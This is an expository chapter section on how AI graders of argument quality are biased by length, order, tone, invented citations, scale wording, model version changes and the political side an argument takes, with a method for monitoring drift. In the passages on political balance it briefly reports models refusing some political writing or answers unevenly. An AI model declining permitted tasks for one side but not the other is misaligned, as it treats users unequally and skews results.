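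## What changes a score when the argument's merit does not

If a model and the crowd workers both favour long arguments, their scores will agree because of length rather than merit. To detect such biases, researchers change one feature of a text, keep its reasoning the same, and measure how much the score changes.

An argument might include the premise that some low-income residents skip trips because they cannot afford the fare. Calling this heartbreaking does not change the reasoning, so a grader of cogency should give both versions the same score. One such pair proves little, because a grader may score the same text differently each time, and a rewrite can change the content by accident. A good experiment uses many texts, checks that each rewrite kept the content, and measures how often scores change when the same text is graded again.

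### Emotional tone

Chen and Eger (2025), in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, ran such an experiment on real arguments. They took 250 pairs from the Dagstuhl corpus, British and German parliamentary debates, and a set of German arguments. The arguments in each pair took the same side, but one was emotional and the other neutral. GPT-4o made the emotional one calmer and the neutral one more emotional. Crowd workers checked a sample of the rewrites and rated them 4.5 out of 5 for preserving the content. People and 11 models then judged which argument in each version of a pair was more convincing.

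When emotion was added to an argument, people kept the same verdict in roughly 54% to 62% of cases, depending on the source of the arguments, and the models did so in about 48% to 68%. In parliamentary debates, added emotion helped an argument with human readers more often than it hurt. On the Dagstuhl arguments, it helped in about 18% of cases and hurt in about 18%. Some of these changes are probably noise. The models changed their verdicts about as often as people did, but on individual pairs they matched people's judgments little better than chance.

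Whether the effect of emotional tone on a score is a bias depends on what the score measures. Wachsmuth and colleagues' taxonomy includes emotional appeal in effectiveness, so tone can properly affect that score, but it shouldn't affect cogency. Telling a grader to be objective can overcorrect for emotion. With one prompt, which included a sample answer that mentioned a logical fallacy, GPT-3.5 and the smallest model penalised emotion more often than they rewarded it.

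### Warnings and self-critique

Two easy remedies are to warn the model about a bias before it judges and to have it check its verdict for bias afterwards. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested both in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* on general text, mostly factual and mathematical questions with a right answer. The model chose between two answers. The table shows how often it chose correctly or, for order bias, how often it gave the same verdict when the answers were swapped.

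| Feature | Claude Opus 4.6: no remedy | Warning | Self-critique | Gemma 4 26B: no remedy | Warning | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 94.0% | 95.2% | 98.6% | 76.4% | 75.4% | 91.6% |
| Order | 87.4% | 85.6% | 91.8% | 83.7% | 86.4% | 87.8% |
| Positive tone | 86.4% | 90.8% | 89.8% | 78.9% | 81.2% | 82.5% |
| Fake authorities | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |
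| Confident phrasing | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.4% | 92.8% | 96.4% | 96.2% |
| Neat formatting | 97.6% | 96.8% | 98.4% | 91.2% | 90.8% | 95.6% |

Across three models and seven biases, self-critique helped in 20 of 21 cases but required extra requests. Warnings were less reliable and sometimes made results slightly worse.

These results probably overstate how well the remedies work. In the tests of authority, confidence and formatting, the wrong answer always had the attractive feature. A judge that rejected every answer with a citation would have scored 100% on the fake-authority test, so the test can't distinguish a fair judge from one that overcorrects.

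A warning also works only for a bias that someone has thought of. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for others. A large model rewrote wrong answers in many ways, and the researchers recorded which rewrites misled seven smaller models. They found, for example, a preference for new or unusual information. The rewrites raised error rates by 6.9 percentage points on average. The search found 48 biases in a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and 19 in one with 14 billion. All these figures are probably too high, because the study counted any rewrite that raised the error rate as a bias, and some will have raised it by chance.

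### Length

Padding tests the effect of length most cleanly because it adds words without adding reasons. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) added a harmless string of text to chatbot answers. Their measure of length bias was .55 for the very small Qwen3-1.7B and about .13 for the stronger MiniMax models. Of the remedies in the table above, self-critique largely fixed Gemma's problem with length, while a warning didn't help.

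A preference for longer texts is harder to interpret when the extra length is not padding. *MTalk-Bench* (2025) reports a length preference of 17.3% for model judges and 12.9% for people in spoken dialogue, but the longer responses may often have been better. Long arguments may also contain more premises, so a grader that subtracted points for length would penalize writers for giving more reasons.

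*Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) found that, with a plain prompt, models judged short arguments from actual debates more accurately than longer ones. Sample answers and step-by-step reasoning reduced the difference.

### Order of presentation

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, showed models 1,120 pairs of chatbot answers in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave contradictory verdicts on 25.3% of the pairs, Qwen3-4B on 44.4% and Llama 3 8B on 76.2%. Some of these contradictions are run-to-run noise. Stronger models do better, but Yang and colleagues found that swapping the order of the answers still changed 14.7% of MiniMax-M2.7's verdicts.

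The usual remedy is to have the model compare the arguments in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as a tie. This cancels any advantage from position, but it doubles the number of queries and leaves fewer clear verdicts. Feng and colleagues also had models write their own criteria before judging, which reduced inconsistency by 16.1%. People were inconsistent too, at a rate of about a third on hard comparisons.

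### Fluency

Confident phrasing and neat formatting did little harm in Yin and colleagues' tests, but a capable model could often work out the right answers to those questions. Fluency is more dangerous when the grader can't check the facts. In *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026), models judged replies in debates that drew on retrieved documents. The judges could agree that a reply was convincing even when the evidence didn't support it. Their consensus differed most from the official labels on the criterion that required factual support.

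Graders seem to agree more with people when they check the sources first. *ConQRet* (Dhole, Shu and Agichtein, 2025) had GPT-4o judge long arguments from ProCon.org, a debate site that cites its sources. When GPT-4o first rated how relevant each source was and how well the sources supported the argument, its agreement with people about argument quality rose from an alpha of .18 to .43.

### Named authorities

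Fake authorities did the most damage in Yin and colleagues' tests. When invented citations were added to the wrong answers, Gemma did no better than a coin toss. The questions were probably not too hard for it, since it got 93% right in the test of confident phrasing, which drew on the same collection. Self-critique helped less here than a warning did. In its critiques, Claude typically identified the citation as fake and the claim as false, but still called the verdict unbiased.

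Prestige affects scores even without a citation. *When AI reviews science* (2026) added one sentence to the prompt saying that a scientific paper came from a "world-leading lab", and the scores two models gave it rose by 0.25 points on average.

Scientific peer review can hide authors' names, but an argument may need to cite an expert. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark of biased language in news, treats citing an expert as a problem only when the credential replaces evidence. For example, "A leading economist supports free buses" offers only a credential, while "The economist's survey found that a third of riders had skipped trips" also offers evidence. A rubric can include this distinction, but the grader may still give credit for an invented survey.

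### The wording and numbering of the scale

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had models score chatbot answers on a five-point scale and changed only the scoring instructions. The table shows how many of 2,780 scores changed.

| Change to the instructions | GPT-4o | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| List the scale from 5 to 1 instead of 1 to 5 | 23.6% | 46.2% |
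| Use the letters E to A | 18.2% | 30.5% |
| Use Roman numerals | 16.5% | 33.0% |
| Add a sample answer worth 5 | 45.5% | 36.5% |

When GPT-4o's score changed, it moved by about 1.2 points on average. The first three changes have no bearing on quality, but the sample answer shows the model what a 5 looks like, so some of the score changes it caused may be corrections.

The format of the prompt can also change an argument's score. Dhole and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score the Dagstuhl arguments on all 15 dimensions at once and found that its scores varied substantially with the order of the dimensions. Averaging over three orders raised its agreement with the experts on overall quality from .16 to .35, though some of that gain may come from reducing other random error. A newspaper should at least use the same format for every comment so that it treats writers alike, but its choice of format can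 still affect who passes a fixed threshold.

### When the argument gets worse

A grader could ignore every surface feature and still miss bad reasoning. Researchers test for this by making an argument's reasoning worse and checking whether its score falls.

The ProCon.org arguments average 32 sentences, and Dhole and colleagues had GPT-4o replace 5 or 20 of them with sentences that contradicted the sources. Two graders, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, gave lower scores for factual support and argument quality as the number of false sentences rose. But when the researchers added versions with 2 and 10 false sentences, the graders could not reliably distinguish neighbouring levels. They may therefore detect that an argument is mostly false but miss a couple of false premises, even when given the sources.

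The researchers also replaced some sources with irrelevant ones. The table compares the true share of relevant sources with two kinds of model rating.

| Sources replaced | True share relevant | One rating for all sources | Each source rated separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | .51 | .92 | .55 |
| 10% | .34 | .85 | .47 |
| 20% | .25 | .82 | .35 |
| 50% | .10 | .91 | .17 |
| 70% | .04 | .82 | .06 |

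The single rating was higher with half the sources replaced than with a tenth replaced, so it was useless for detecting irrelevant material. The separate ratings closely followed the true share of replaced sources. This suggests having a grader check the relevance of each premise separately, although the test used whole documents rather than premises. The result doesn't contradict Dev and colleagues' finding that splitting a rubric makes essay scores less accurate, because here the model applied the same criterion to each source.

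#### Missing premises

Models tend to overlook a missing premise because they fill it in themselves. In a formal puzzle from *LogicGraph* (2026), a solution concluded that a system was "controlled" from the facts that it was operational and had dispensers, but left out the rule that connects them. A formal checker rejected the step, while the model judges accepted it. *ReportLogic* (2026) planted defects in AI-written research reports and found that o3, a reasoning model, was especially likely to overlook the defect when the link between evidence and claim was missing. o3 probably inferred the link.

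Graders are often right to fill gaps in everyday arguments. An argument for free buses doesn't need to state that riders prefer not to pay. But if it assumes, without saying so, that the city can do without the fare money, it skips the point that opponents dispute. A grader that supplies this premise will overrate the argument's sufficiency. Neither study tested ordinary arguments, so it is unclear how often graders make this mistake with them.

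#### Fallacies and true conclusions

Scores fall when a comment contains a fallacy. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) compared ratings of the logic in comments with and without fallacies, labelled as written by a person, an AI or both. Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered its ratings the most, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered its ratings less, by 0.49 points for comments labelled as AI-written. The drop in the models' ratings was fairly stable across labels, and the labels influenced people more.

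However, a lower score doesn't prove that the grader identified the flaw. In *ArgBench* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B had to name the fallacy in an argument that either there are objective rights and wrongs or torturing babies for fun could be right. The model focused on the choice between two extremes and missed the emotional appeal.

A correct conclusion can also lead a grader to miss bad reasoning. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) documents mathematical solutions that reach the right answer through flawed steps, and cites earlier findings that model judges tend to overlook logical fallacies. A model that doesn't know the answer may be no better at spotting the flaws. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) points out that checking the reasoning often takes the same knowledge as checking the answer.

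None of this shows how much a true conclusion raises the score for bad reasoning. Researchers could measure that by attaching the same bad reasoning to a true conclusion and a false one, then comparing the scores. Policy questions have no answer key, but bad reasoning about them might similarly score higher when its conclusion matches the model's own view.

### Machine-written text

*Right Is Not Enough* cites earlier findings that model judges favour text similar in style to their own. A grader that favoured machine-written text could rank it above better human work on tasks like those in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, for which Hong (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the work of the research group Epoch AI. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

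A model might favour its own writing because it recognises the text as its own, or because it writes and judges by the same standards. A model that rewards a neat closing summary, for example, will tend to write one and will then score the result highly. If shared standards are the cause, the model should also favour other models with similar habits, which would fit the finding that graders from five model families all scored GPT-4.1's speeches above those of expert debaters.

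Some evidence suggests that authorship labels matter little. Yin and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 review verdicts labelled as its own or another model's, and its accuracy differed by at most 0.8 percentage points. The test used verdicts rather than essays or arguments, but it suggests that hiding who wrote a text won't remove a grader's preference for its own writing. The other common remedy, using a grader from a different company, will also do little if models share a style.

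A better test would follow Chen and Eger's method. A model would rewrite people's arguments in its own style, people would check that the content was unchanged, and the grader would score both versions. If the rewritten versions got higher scores for cogency, commenters who used a chatbot to polish their prose would have an unfair advantage.

### When the provider replaces the model

A newspaper that tracks the quality of its comments over several years will probably have to change graders. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, measured what happens when a newer version of a model scores the same machine-learning research proposals. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows roughly how much of the top 30% would have changed if the same version had scored the proposals twice.

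| Replacement | Average shift, in standard deviations | Share of the top 30% that changed | Expected without a replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 25% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter (possibly chance) | 39% | 4% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 45% |

Gemma had the smallest average shift but the largest real change in ranking. Its new version was much stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so no single correction could make the new scores comparable with the old. The new Mistral version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each.

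Switching from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 lowered scores by 0.73 standard deviations. On a newspaper's chart, that shift would look like a sharp decline in the quality of its comments. Newer models aren't always better judges, either. Yang and colleagues made 18 comparisons between neighbouring models in two series and found a reliable gain in accuracy in only two.

#### A fixed set of reference arguments

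The newspaper can check whether the grader has changed, rather than the comments, by having the current model regularly rescore a fixed set of arguments that people have already scored. The arguments and the human scores stay the same, so any change in the gap between human and model scores must come from the grader.

Chance variation makes this harder than it sounds. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, found that a standard significance test, repeated after every new score, raised a false alarm in 75% of trials in which nothing had changed. Li instead uses a running total that works like a gambler's bets against the grader being unchanged. It starts at 1, and after each rescored argument the program calculates

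new total = old total × (1 + *λ* × (*q* − *g*))

where *g* is the current gap between the model's score and the human score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, *q* is the average gap at the start, and *λ* is the size of the bet. If the grader hasn't changed, the total has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the monitoring lasts. Suppose a new version scores every reference argument lower by a tenth of the scale. With *λ* at 1, the total grows by 5% each time and passes 20 after 62 arguments. A second total with the sign reversed detects a more lenient grader.

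Li tested the method on chatbot answers by switching the grader from Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.5 Flash without notifying the monitor. The monitor detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the answers.

A reference set can also show what to do about a new version. Zhang and Yang recommend about 200 requests before the switch. If the scores bunch together, as Mistral's did, the newspaper shouldn't use the new model. If the ranking has changed by more than the usual noise, it should rescore the old comments or keep the old model. If the scores have only shifted up or down overall, it can adjust them. With GPT-5.5, such an adjustment cut the share of proposals that the two versions placed on opposite sides of the cut-off from 33% to 19%. The reference arguments should resemble the comments the newspaper receives. GPT-5.5 looked 0.45 standard deviations stricter on the reference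 proposals, compared with 0.73 on the full collection.

*PromptOps* (2026) describes how an unchanged model can start to agree less with people because the material changes, for example when commenters take up a new topic. A fixed reference set wouldn't reveal this, because its scores would stay the same, so the newspaper also needs people to rate a sample of recent comments from time to time.

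## Whether graders favour conclusions they share

Stance bias is a difference in score caused by the side an argument takes and not by its quality. A grader biased towards certain conclusions would give lower scores to everyone who argues against them. A bias towards long or polished arguments need not favour one side, because people on every side can write them.

Models lean one way on many issues. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) asked nine models neutrally worded questions about contested issues in the United States, from abortion to school uniforms. In 38.6% of model-issue pairs, the model gave the same answer at least 95% of the time. Researchers often call such consistent answers a model's beliefs, whether or not they reflect anything like human belief. These beliefs affect a quality score in two ways, only one of which is a fault.

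### Disbelieving a premise and disliking a conclusion

Suppose one reader argues for free buses by claiming that most new riders would otherwise have driven, and another argues against them by claiming that most would otherwise have walked. At most one of these premises is true. If a grader's training data suggests that free buses mainly attract people who used to walk, it will give the first reader a lower score for acceptability. In doing so it follows the rubric, which defines acceptability as whether a premise is worthy of being believed.

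Now suppose the grader leans towards free buses. It scores the second reader's premises as insufficient, although it would have scored equally strong premises for the other side as sufficient. The lower score is a mistake in this case, because relevance and sufficiency concern the link between premises and conclusion, and the grader's view of the conclusion should not affect them.

An overall score doesn't show whether the grader rejected a premise or marked the argument down for its conclusion. One way to find out is to have the grader score sufficiency again while taking every premise as true. If the gap in scores between the two sides disappears, it came from the premises. This works only if the model can set its beliefs aside when told to, which some models do badly.

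### Why belief cannot be taken out of acceptability

A newspaper could drop acceptability from its rubric, but false arguments would then score as highly as true ones, as happens with Rocha and colleagues' grader.

The newspaper could instead pass any premise that a reasonable person might believe. Somebody would then have to decide who is reasonable, and a loose enough standard would pass almost any premise. It could ask whether the audience would believe the premise, but that replaces the model's beliefs with the majority's, and arguments that rest on unpopular truths would score badly. Or it could give the grader documents to check premises against, which makes the score depend on who chose the documents. The score still depends on someone's beliefs in all three cases, but critics can read the documents and object to them.

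For the same reason, equal average scores for both sides are not always correct. In a debate over whether vaccines cause autism, one side's main premise is false, so a grader that scored the sides equally on acceptability would be wrong. In a debate over whether schools should require vaccination, both sides can argue from true premises about disease and personal freedom, so a large gap between their scores would be more suspicious. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) similarly note in *Arbiters of Ambivalence* that people's disagreement over a question is not in itself a sufficient reason for a model to stay neutral on it.

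### Are the models' factual beliefs tilted?

If a grader has to rely on its beliefs, it matters whether those beliefs are wrong more often in one political direction. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, tested this with published findings in economics. A supporter of government intervention and a supporter of free markets would often predict different results from the same policy. For example, the first might expect a higher minimum wage to sustain employment, and the second might expect it to reduce hiring. Lee and colleagues found 878 cases in which the published result matched only one of the two predictions, and asked 20 models for the direction of the effect.

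On average, the models were right 70.3% of the time when the result matched the interventionist prediction and 59.8% when it matched the market one. Seventeen of the 20 models were more accurate on the interventionist results. The gap was about 20 percentage points in healthcare but only 1 point in trade. When the researchers matched the two groups of findings by topic and difficulty, the gap was still 9.5 points, though the difficulty ratings came from a model.

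Much of this gap could come from sensible guessing. Of the 878 results, 57.7% matched the interventionist prediction. A model that knew 30% of the answers and guessed the rest, choosing the interventionist answer 57.7% of the time, would be right on 70.4% of the interventionist results and 59.6% of the market ones, almost exactly the observed averages. This calculation is rough because it allows only two answers, while the models had four to choose from. Of the models' answers that matched either prediction, 59.5% were interventionist, slightly more than the published results justify. So the models may have a real tilt towards interventionist answers, but a much smaller one than the 10-point gap suggests.

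Even a grader that guesses sensibly would treat some writers unfairly, because it would be less likely to accept true findings that go against the usual pattern. That pattern could also reflect which results economists look for and journals publish.

The tilt varies between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 were slightly more accurate on the market side, by 0.9 and 3.3 points. A newspaper could therefore reduce the problem by testing several models on facts that matter in its own debates before asking any of them to judge acceptability.

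### When a valid argument has an unbelievable conclusion

To show that a grader is marking down the reasoning itself, researchers need arguments whose reasoning is known to be equally good, such as valid syllogisms. A syllogism has two premises and a conclusion, and it is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats" is valid in traditional logic, although a premise and the conclusion are absurd. People often call such arguments invalid because they don't believe the conclusion.

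In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025), Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi built 1,280 syllogisms about familiar categories such as dogs and cats. They had models judge validity, with and without writing out their reasoning. The table shows how often two of the models were right on a test set.

| Syllogism | Qwen2.5-32B, no reasoning | With reasoning | Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | With reasoning |
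|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, true conclusion | 100% | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| Valid, false conclusion | 61% | 93% | 61% | 93% |
| Invalid, false conclusion | 98% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Invalid, true conclusion | 68% | 87% | 91% | 99% |

Without written reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B both rejected about four in ten valid arguments that led to a false conclusion. Bertolazzi and colleagues measure the effect as the drop in accuracy caused by an unhelpful conclusion, calculated separately for valid and invalid arguments and then averaged. With written reasoning, the effect fell from 35 percentage points to about 10 for Qwen2.5-32B, and from 21 to less than 2 for Qwen3-14B.

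The researchers also looked for a cause inside the models. They found one pattern of internal activity that separates "valid" from "invalid" judgments and another that separates "true" from "false". These two patterns were much more similar to each other than to patterns for unrelated concepts. Adding the pattern for "true" could make a model call an invalid argument valid, so these models partly use the same internal signal for validity and truth.

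*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) reports a similar bias in 12 of 14 models. The bias averaged 10.8 points, and ranged from less than 2 in the best models to 46.9 in the weaker ones. The largest figures are doubtful because the paper groups syllogisms made of nonsense words with those whose conclusions are unbelievable. Going by its reported counts, a model that answered "incorrect" to every item would score 78% where logic and belief agree and 26% where they conflict, so it would show a bias of 52 points without reading the items. Bertolazzi and colleagues' measure doesn't have this flaw, because a model that always gives the same answer scores zero on it.

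These results give a newspaper a reason to have its grader write out its reasoning before scoring relevance or sufficiency, even though, as noted earlier, omitting the reasoning often gave better scores on other tasks. But a model can work out the one right answer to a syllogism step by step, whereas deciding if three premises are enough to justify free buses takes judgment, so even careful reasoning may leave more room for the grader's opinion.

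### Mirrored arguments

The best test with ordinary arguments uses mirrored pairs. Researchers write two arguments with the same structure, length and kind of evidence, one for each side, and have the model grade them separately. Over many pairs, any consistent gap in grades must come from the side taken, provided the two arguments in each pair are equally good.

Somebody has to certify that they are, and this is harder than it sounds. Take this pair:

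> A study of 40 cities found that free buses reduced car traffic. Our city should make its buses free.

> A study of 40 cities found that free buses did not reduce car traffic. Our city should keep its fares.

The two arguments differ only in their findings and conclusions. But if one finding is closer to what real studies show, the grader should rate it as more acceptable. Telling the grader to take both findings as given solves that problem, but the two conclusions may still require different amounts of evidence. Free buses cost money, so one can reasonably demand more evidence for introducing them than for keeping the current fares. Someone else might reply that the current fares also do harm and deserve no such advantage. Anyone who certifies the two arguments as equal takes a position on this question, which is close to the political dispute itself.

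Pairs built around public figures and causes are even easier to dispute. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) matched topics such as Obama with Reagan, and socialism with capitalism. Models wrote for and against each topic, and a judge model compared the results for unequal framing. On their scale, where 100% means no unequal treatment, GPT-5.5 scored 38.0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 40.5% and Grok 4.3 25.2%. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to write a similar one of Islam.

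Phan and colleagues argue that bias is inconsistency, not strong opinion. Someone who dislikes all animals equally, for example, isn't biased against cats. This is a useful standard for a grader, which can be harsh as long as it is equally harsh to everyone. But the standard works only for things that deserve equal treatment, and two presidents or two religions may differ in ways that justify different criticism. Another limitation is that the study tested how models write, and a model that writes unevenly might still grade evenly.

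Training can make a model more consistent. After Phan and colleagues rewarded a small Qwen model for treating both sides alike, its score rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, higher than that of any larger model they tested. But the reward was highest for answers halfway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample. A grader that learned to treat that midpoint as correct would make mistakes wherever one side has the better evidence.

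Another way to make a pair equal is to hide who is involved. *Poli-Bias* (2026) gave models mirrored scenarios about international conflicts, with the countries swapped, and had Claude judge whether the models had treated the two countries differently. Hiding the countries' names from Claude had only a minor effect on its scores. This is good evidence that a recent model can grade politically charged text without reacting much to who benefits. Hiding names suits arguments that would work equally well for either of two parties or countries, but it can't hide the side of an argument for free buses, because the conclusion reveals it.

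### Can a model certify the balance?

A researcher who needs thousands of pairs will be tempted to let a model check them. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) tested how well Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet recognise political balance by having them rate three sample texts from −100 (right) to +100 (left).

| Text written to be | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Left-leaning | +50.1 |
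| Balanced | +15.5 |
| Right-leaning | −62.3 |

The judges clearly told the three texts apart, but they placed the balanced one somewhat to the left and the right-leaning one further from the centre than the left-leaning one. With only one text of each kind, the choice of texts could explain both results. The right-leaning one, for example, may have been more extreme. The ratings also measure perceived political lean, not argument quality, so they are no evidence that these models would score right-leaning arguments lower for cogency. They do suggest that people from both sides should check a sample of any pairs that a model has certified.

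Models are more useful for labelling which side a real argument takes. A newspaper needs these labels before it can compare the two sides' scores. In *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (2026), Robinson, Williams and colleagues had 22 models place 23,228 arguments from the BBC debate programme *Question Time* on a left-right scale. When people compared pairs of these arguments, the resulting ranking agreed with the best model's at an alpha of .86. Models may still place strongly partisan arguments too close to the centre. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), all the models tested softened strong political judgments towards neutral ones.

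Suppose the newspaper finds that comments from the political right score lower on average. The grader may be biased, or those comments may have been worse that month. An audit of real comments can show where to test for bias, but only mirrored pairs can distinguish between these explanations.

### Judges that pick a winner

Radharapu and colleagues tested how models judge opposing answers to questions people disagree on. They collected about 900 such questions, including moral dilemmas, matters of taste, unsolved scientific problems and political controversies. A model wrote a case of up to 100 words for each of the two possible answers, and another copy of the same model judged the two cases. The judge could declare a tie, and the researchers alternated the order of the answers. They tested five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B.

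The models often said that a question was debatable when asked for their own view, but all five took sides more often when comparing the two cases. They typically favoured "no" on scientific questions with mixed evidence, such as whether cranberry juice prevents urinary infections. On political questions, such as citizenship for children born in the US to undocumented immigrants, they relied on constitutional precedent.

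This shows that a model can sound neutral in conversation and still choose sides as a judge, but not that it favoured a case because of the side it argued. Nobody had established that the two cases were equally good, and a judge should prefer the better one. Earlier studies also found that pairwise comparison tends to turn small differences into clear verdicts. When the models scored each case separately, they often gave two well-written cases equal scores. When the researchers replaced the cases with a bare "yes" and "no", GPT-4o gave both very low scores and became extremely neutral. If it had been rewarding the answer itself, one of the two should have scored higher, unless both were already at the bottom of the scale.

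The debate experiments in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) use criteria closer to argument quality. Four models argued both for and against their own prior beliefs, and a judge model compared the arguments on relevance, clarity and support by evidence. On all three, it significantly preferred the arguments that went against the debaters' beliefs. Models share many opinions, so a judge that favoured conclusions it agreed with would probably have done the opposite. But the judge's beliefs may have differed from the debaters', and the debaters may have put more work into arguing for positions they disagreed with.

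### Holding an opinion and judging an argument

A grader's opinions can change when it reads arguments for the other side. Triedman and Shmatikov tested this by adding arguments from the debate site ProCon.org to prompts. Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to take down historic statues. After reading only arguments in favour, it supported removal every time, and after reading only arguments against, it opposed removal 97.2% of the time. Llama 3.1 405B turned against the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, in every trial when it saw only opposing arguments. Adding one argument for the law reduced this to 6.7% of trials. *Echoes of Agreement* (2025) also reports that models changed their stance when shown arguments against it.

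These results rule out only the crudest kind of stance bias, in which the model dismisses whatever it disagrees with. They don't show that it grades fairly. A good grader can score an argument highly without being persuaded by it, and a model that is persuaded by every argument it reads may be a poor judge of which ones are strong.

In Triedman and Shmatikov's experiment, Claude Opus 4 refused to take a position on gun control in 83.3% of trials, but such refusals disappeared once the prompt contained any arguments. A grader's prompt always contains arguments, so a model that declines to discuss politics may not be a neutral grader. The five models tested on the full set of issues leaned towards the "pro" side on 58% to 79% of them. The pro side may often be the more popular one, or the models may tend to agree with whatever is proposed. A mirrored test should therefore phrase each issue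 both ways, for example as a proposal to end fares and as a proposal to keep them.

#### Party loyalty

People's opinions affect how they rate arguments. In one experiment, Americans rated the arguments for their own party's position as stronger only when they had read that the parties were sharply divided over the issue. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated this experiment and three similar ones with ten models. The models did not reproduce the human pattern. Their ratings of argument strength correlated moderately with Democrats' ratings in one study and hardly at all in another.

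This doesn't make them fair judges, because a model that always marked down one side would not react to party cues either. The correlation between each model's support for a policy and its ratings of the arguments for and against it is more informative. These correlations ranged from .19 to .77, compared with .79 and .90 for people in the two studies that measured this. Pate and colleagues see the weaker link as a sign that models are inconsistent. It is also mildly reassuring, because a grader that scored arguments by whether it agreed with them would show a strong link. A strong link would not prove bias, though, since good arguments ought to change opinions.

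Missing answers were a bigger problem. Only three of the ten models replied often enough to be included in all four studies, and Claude Haiku 4.5 didn't reply often enough to be included in any. How often a model failed to answer depended on the information in the prompt. If a grader skips more comments from one side than from the other, the ranking will be skewed even if every score it gives is fair. A newspaper should count the missing scores for each side as well as compare averages.

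### Unfamiliar language

A grader could also disadvantage one side without favouring the other's conclusions. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) compared texts from political parties in 37 languages and found that ten models had higher perplexity on those of far-right and nationalist parties than on those of social democrats. The pattern was nearly the same before and after the models were trained to follow instructions, which suggests that it comes from the text they were first trained on.

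*Play Favorites* (2025) cites earlier work in which model judges gave higher scores to less surprising text. Together, the two findings imply that nationalist arguments might lose points because their vocabulary is less familiar to the models. Neither study tested this full explanation. Researchers could do so by rewriting a nationalist argument in the style of a social-democratic one and checking whether its cogency score rises.

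Models can also take sides openly. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) reports that most models support posts by Ukrainian political groups and oppose those of Russia's ruling party. A model can support a post without finding it well argued, and a preference between two countries at war may rest on facts as much as on politics. But a grader asked vaguely whether a post is "good" could easily judge it by whether it agrees with the post.

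Asking graders narrower questions should help. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), pairs of model judges that picked different winners still gave the same answer on 85.9% of questions about specific attributes of the texts, compared with 91.9% when they picked the same winner. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how to weigh the attributes. If a newspaper publishes separate scores for acceptability, relevance and sufficiency, readers can see whether a low total comes from a premise the grader doubts or from a fault in the reasoning. This works only if the model judges the criteria separately, and the nearly identical results for logic, rhetoric and dialectic in Ocampo and colleagues' study give some reason to doubt that it does.

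### How a small bias grows at the top of a ranking

Suppose both sides of a debate post the same number of comments and argue equally well. Their scores follow the same normal distribution, except that the grader takes 0.2 standard deviations off the score of every comment from one side, which nobody would notice on an individual comment.

The table shows how many of the selected comments would come from the side that was marked down.

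| Comments selected | Share from the marked-down side |
|---|---|
| Top half | 46% |
| Top tenth | 41% |
| Top hundredth | 37% |

The share falls because the bell curve gets steeper, in proportion to its height, the further out one goes. For every comment from the favoured side with a score of *s*, measured in standard deviations above that side's average, the other side has

e^(−0.2*s* − 0.02)

comments with the same score. At the favoured side's average, that is 98 for every 100. Two standard deviations higher, it is 66 for every 100.

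If a newspaper gets 1,000 such comments a day and features the best ten, the marked-down side can expect 3.7 places a day instead of 5. On any one day, readers could easily attribute the difference to chance. Over a year, that side would have about 1,350 featured comments instead of 1,825. If the newspaper also removed the lowest-scoring tenth, 59% of the removed comments would come from the marked-down side.

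These figures are based on an assumed bias, and the evidence above doesn't establish how large the real one is for any current grader. A newspaper can measure its own grader's bias using mirrored pairs. If the scores within pairs correlate at .5, about 200 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting a bias of 0.2 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a bias half that size takes four times as many pairs.

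Once the newspaper knows the size of the bias, it could add the missing points back. It should calculate the correction from the mirrored pairs, not from the average scores of real comments. Raising the scores of whichever side has the lower average would cancel the bias only if both sides argued equally well. Otherwise, it would reward the side that argued worse.

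## How the choice of rubric shapes the ranking

Mirrored pairs can show that a grader treats both sides of a debate alike, but not that it rewards the right things, because whoever sets the rubric decides what it rewards before grading starts.

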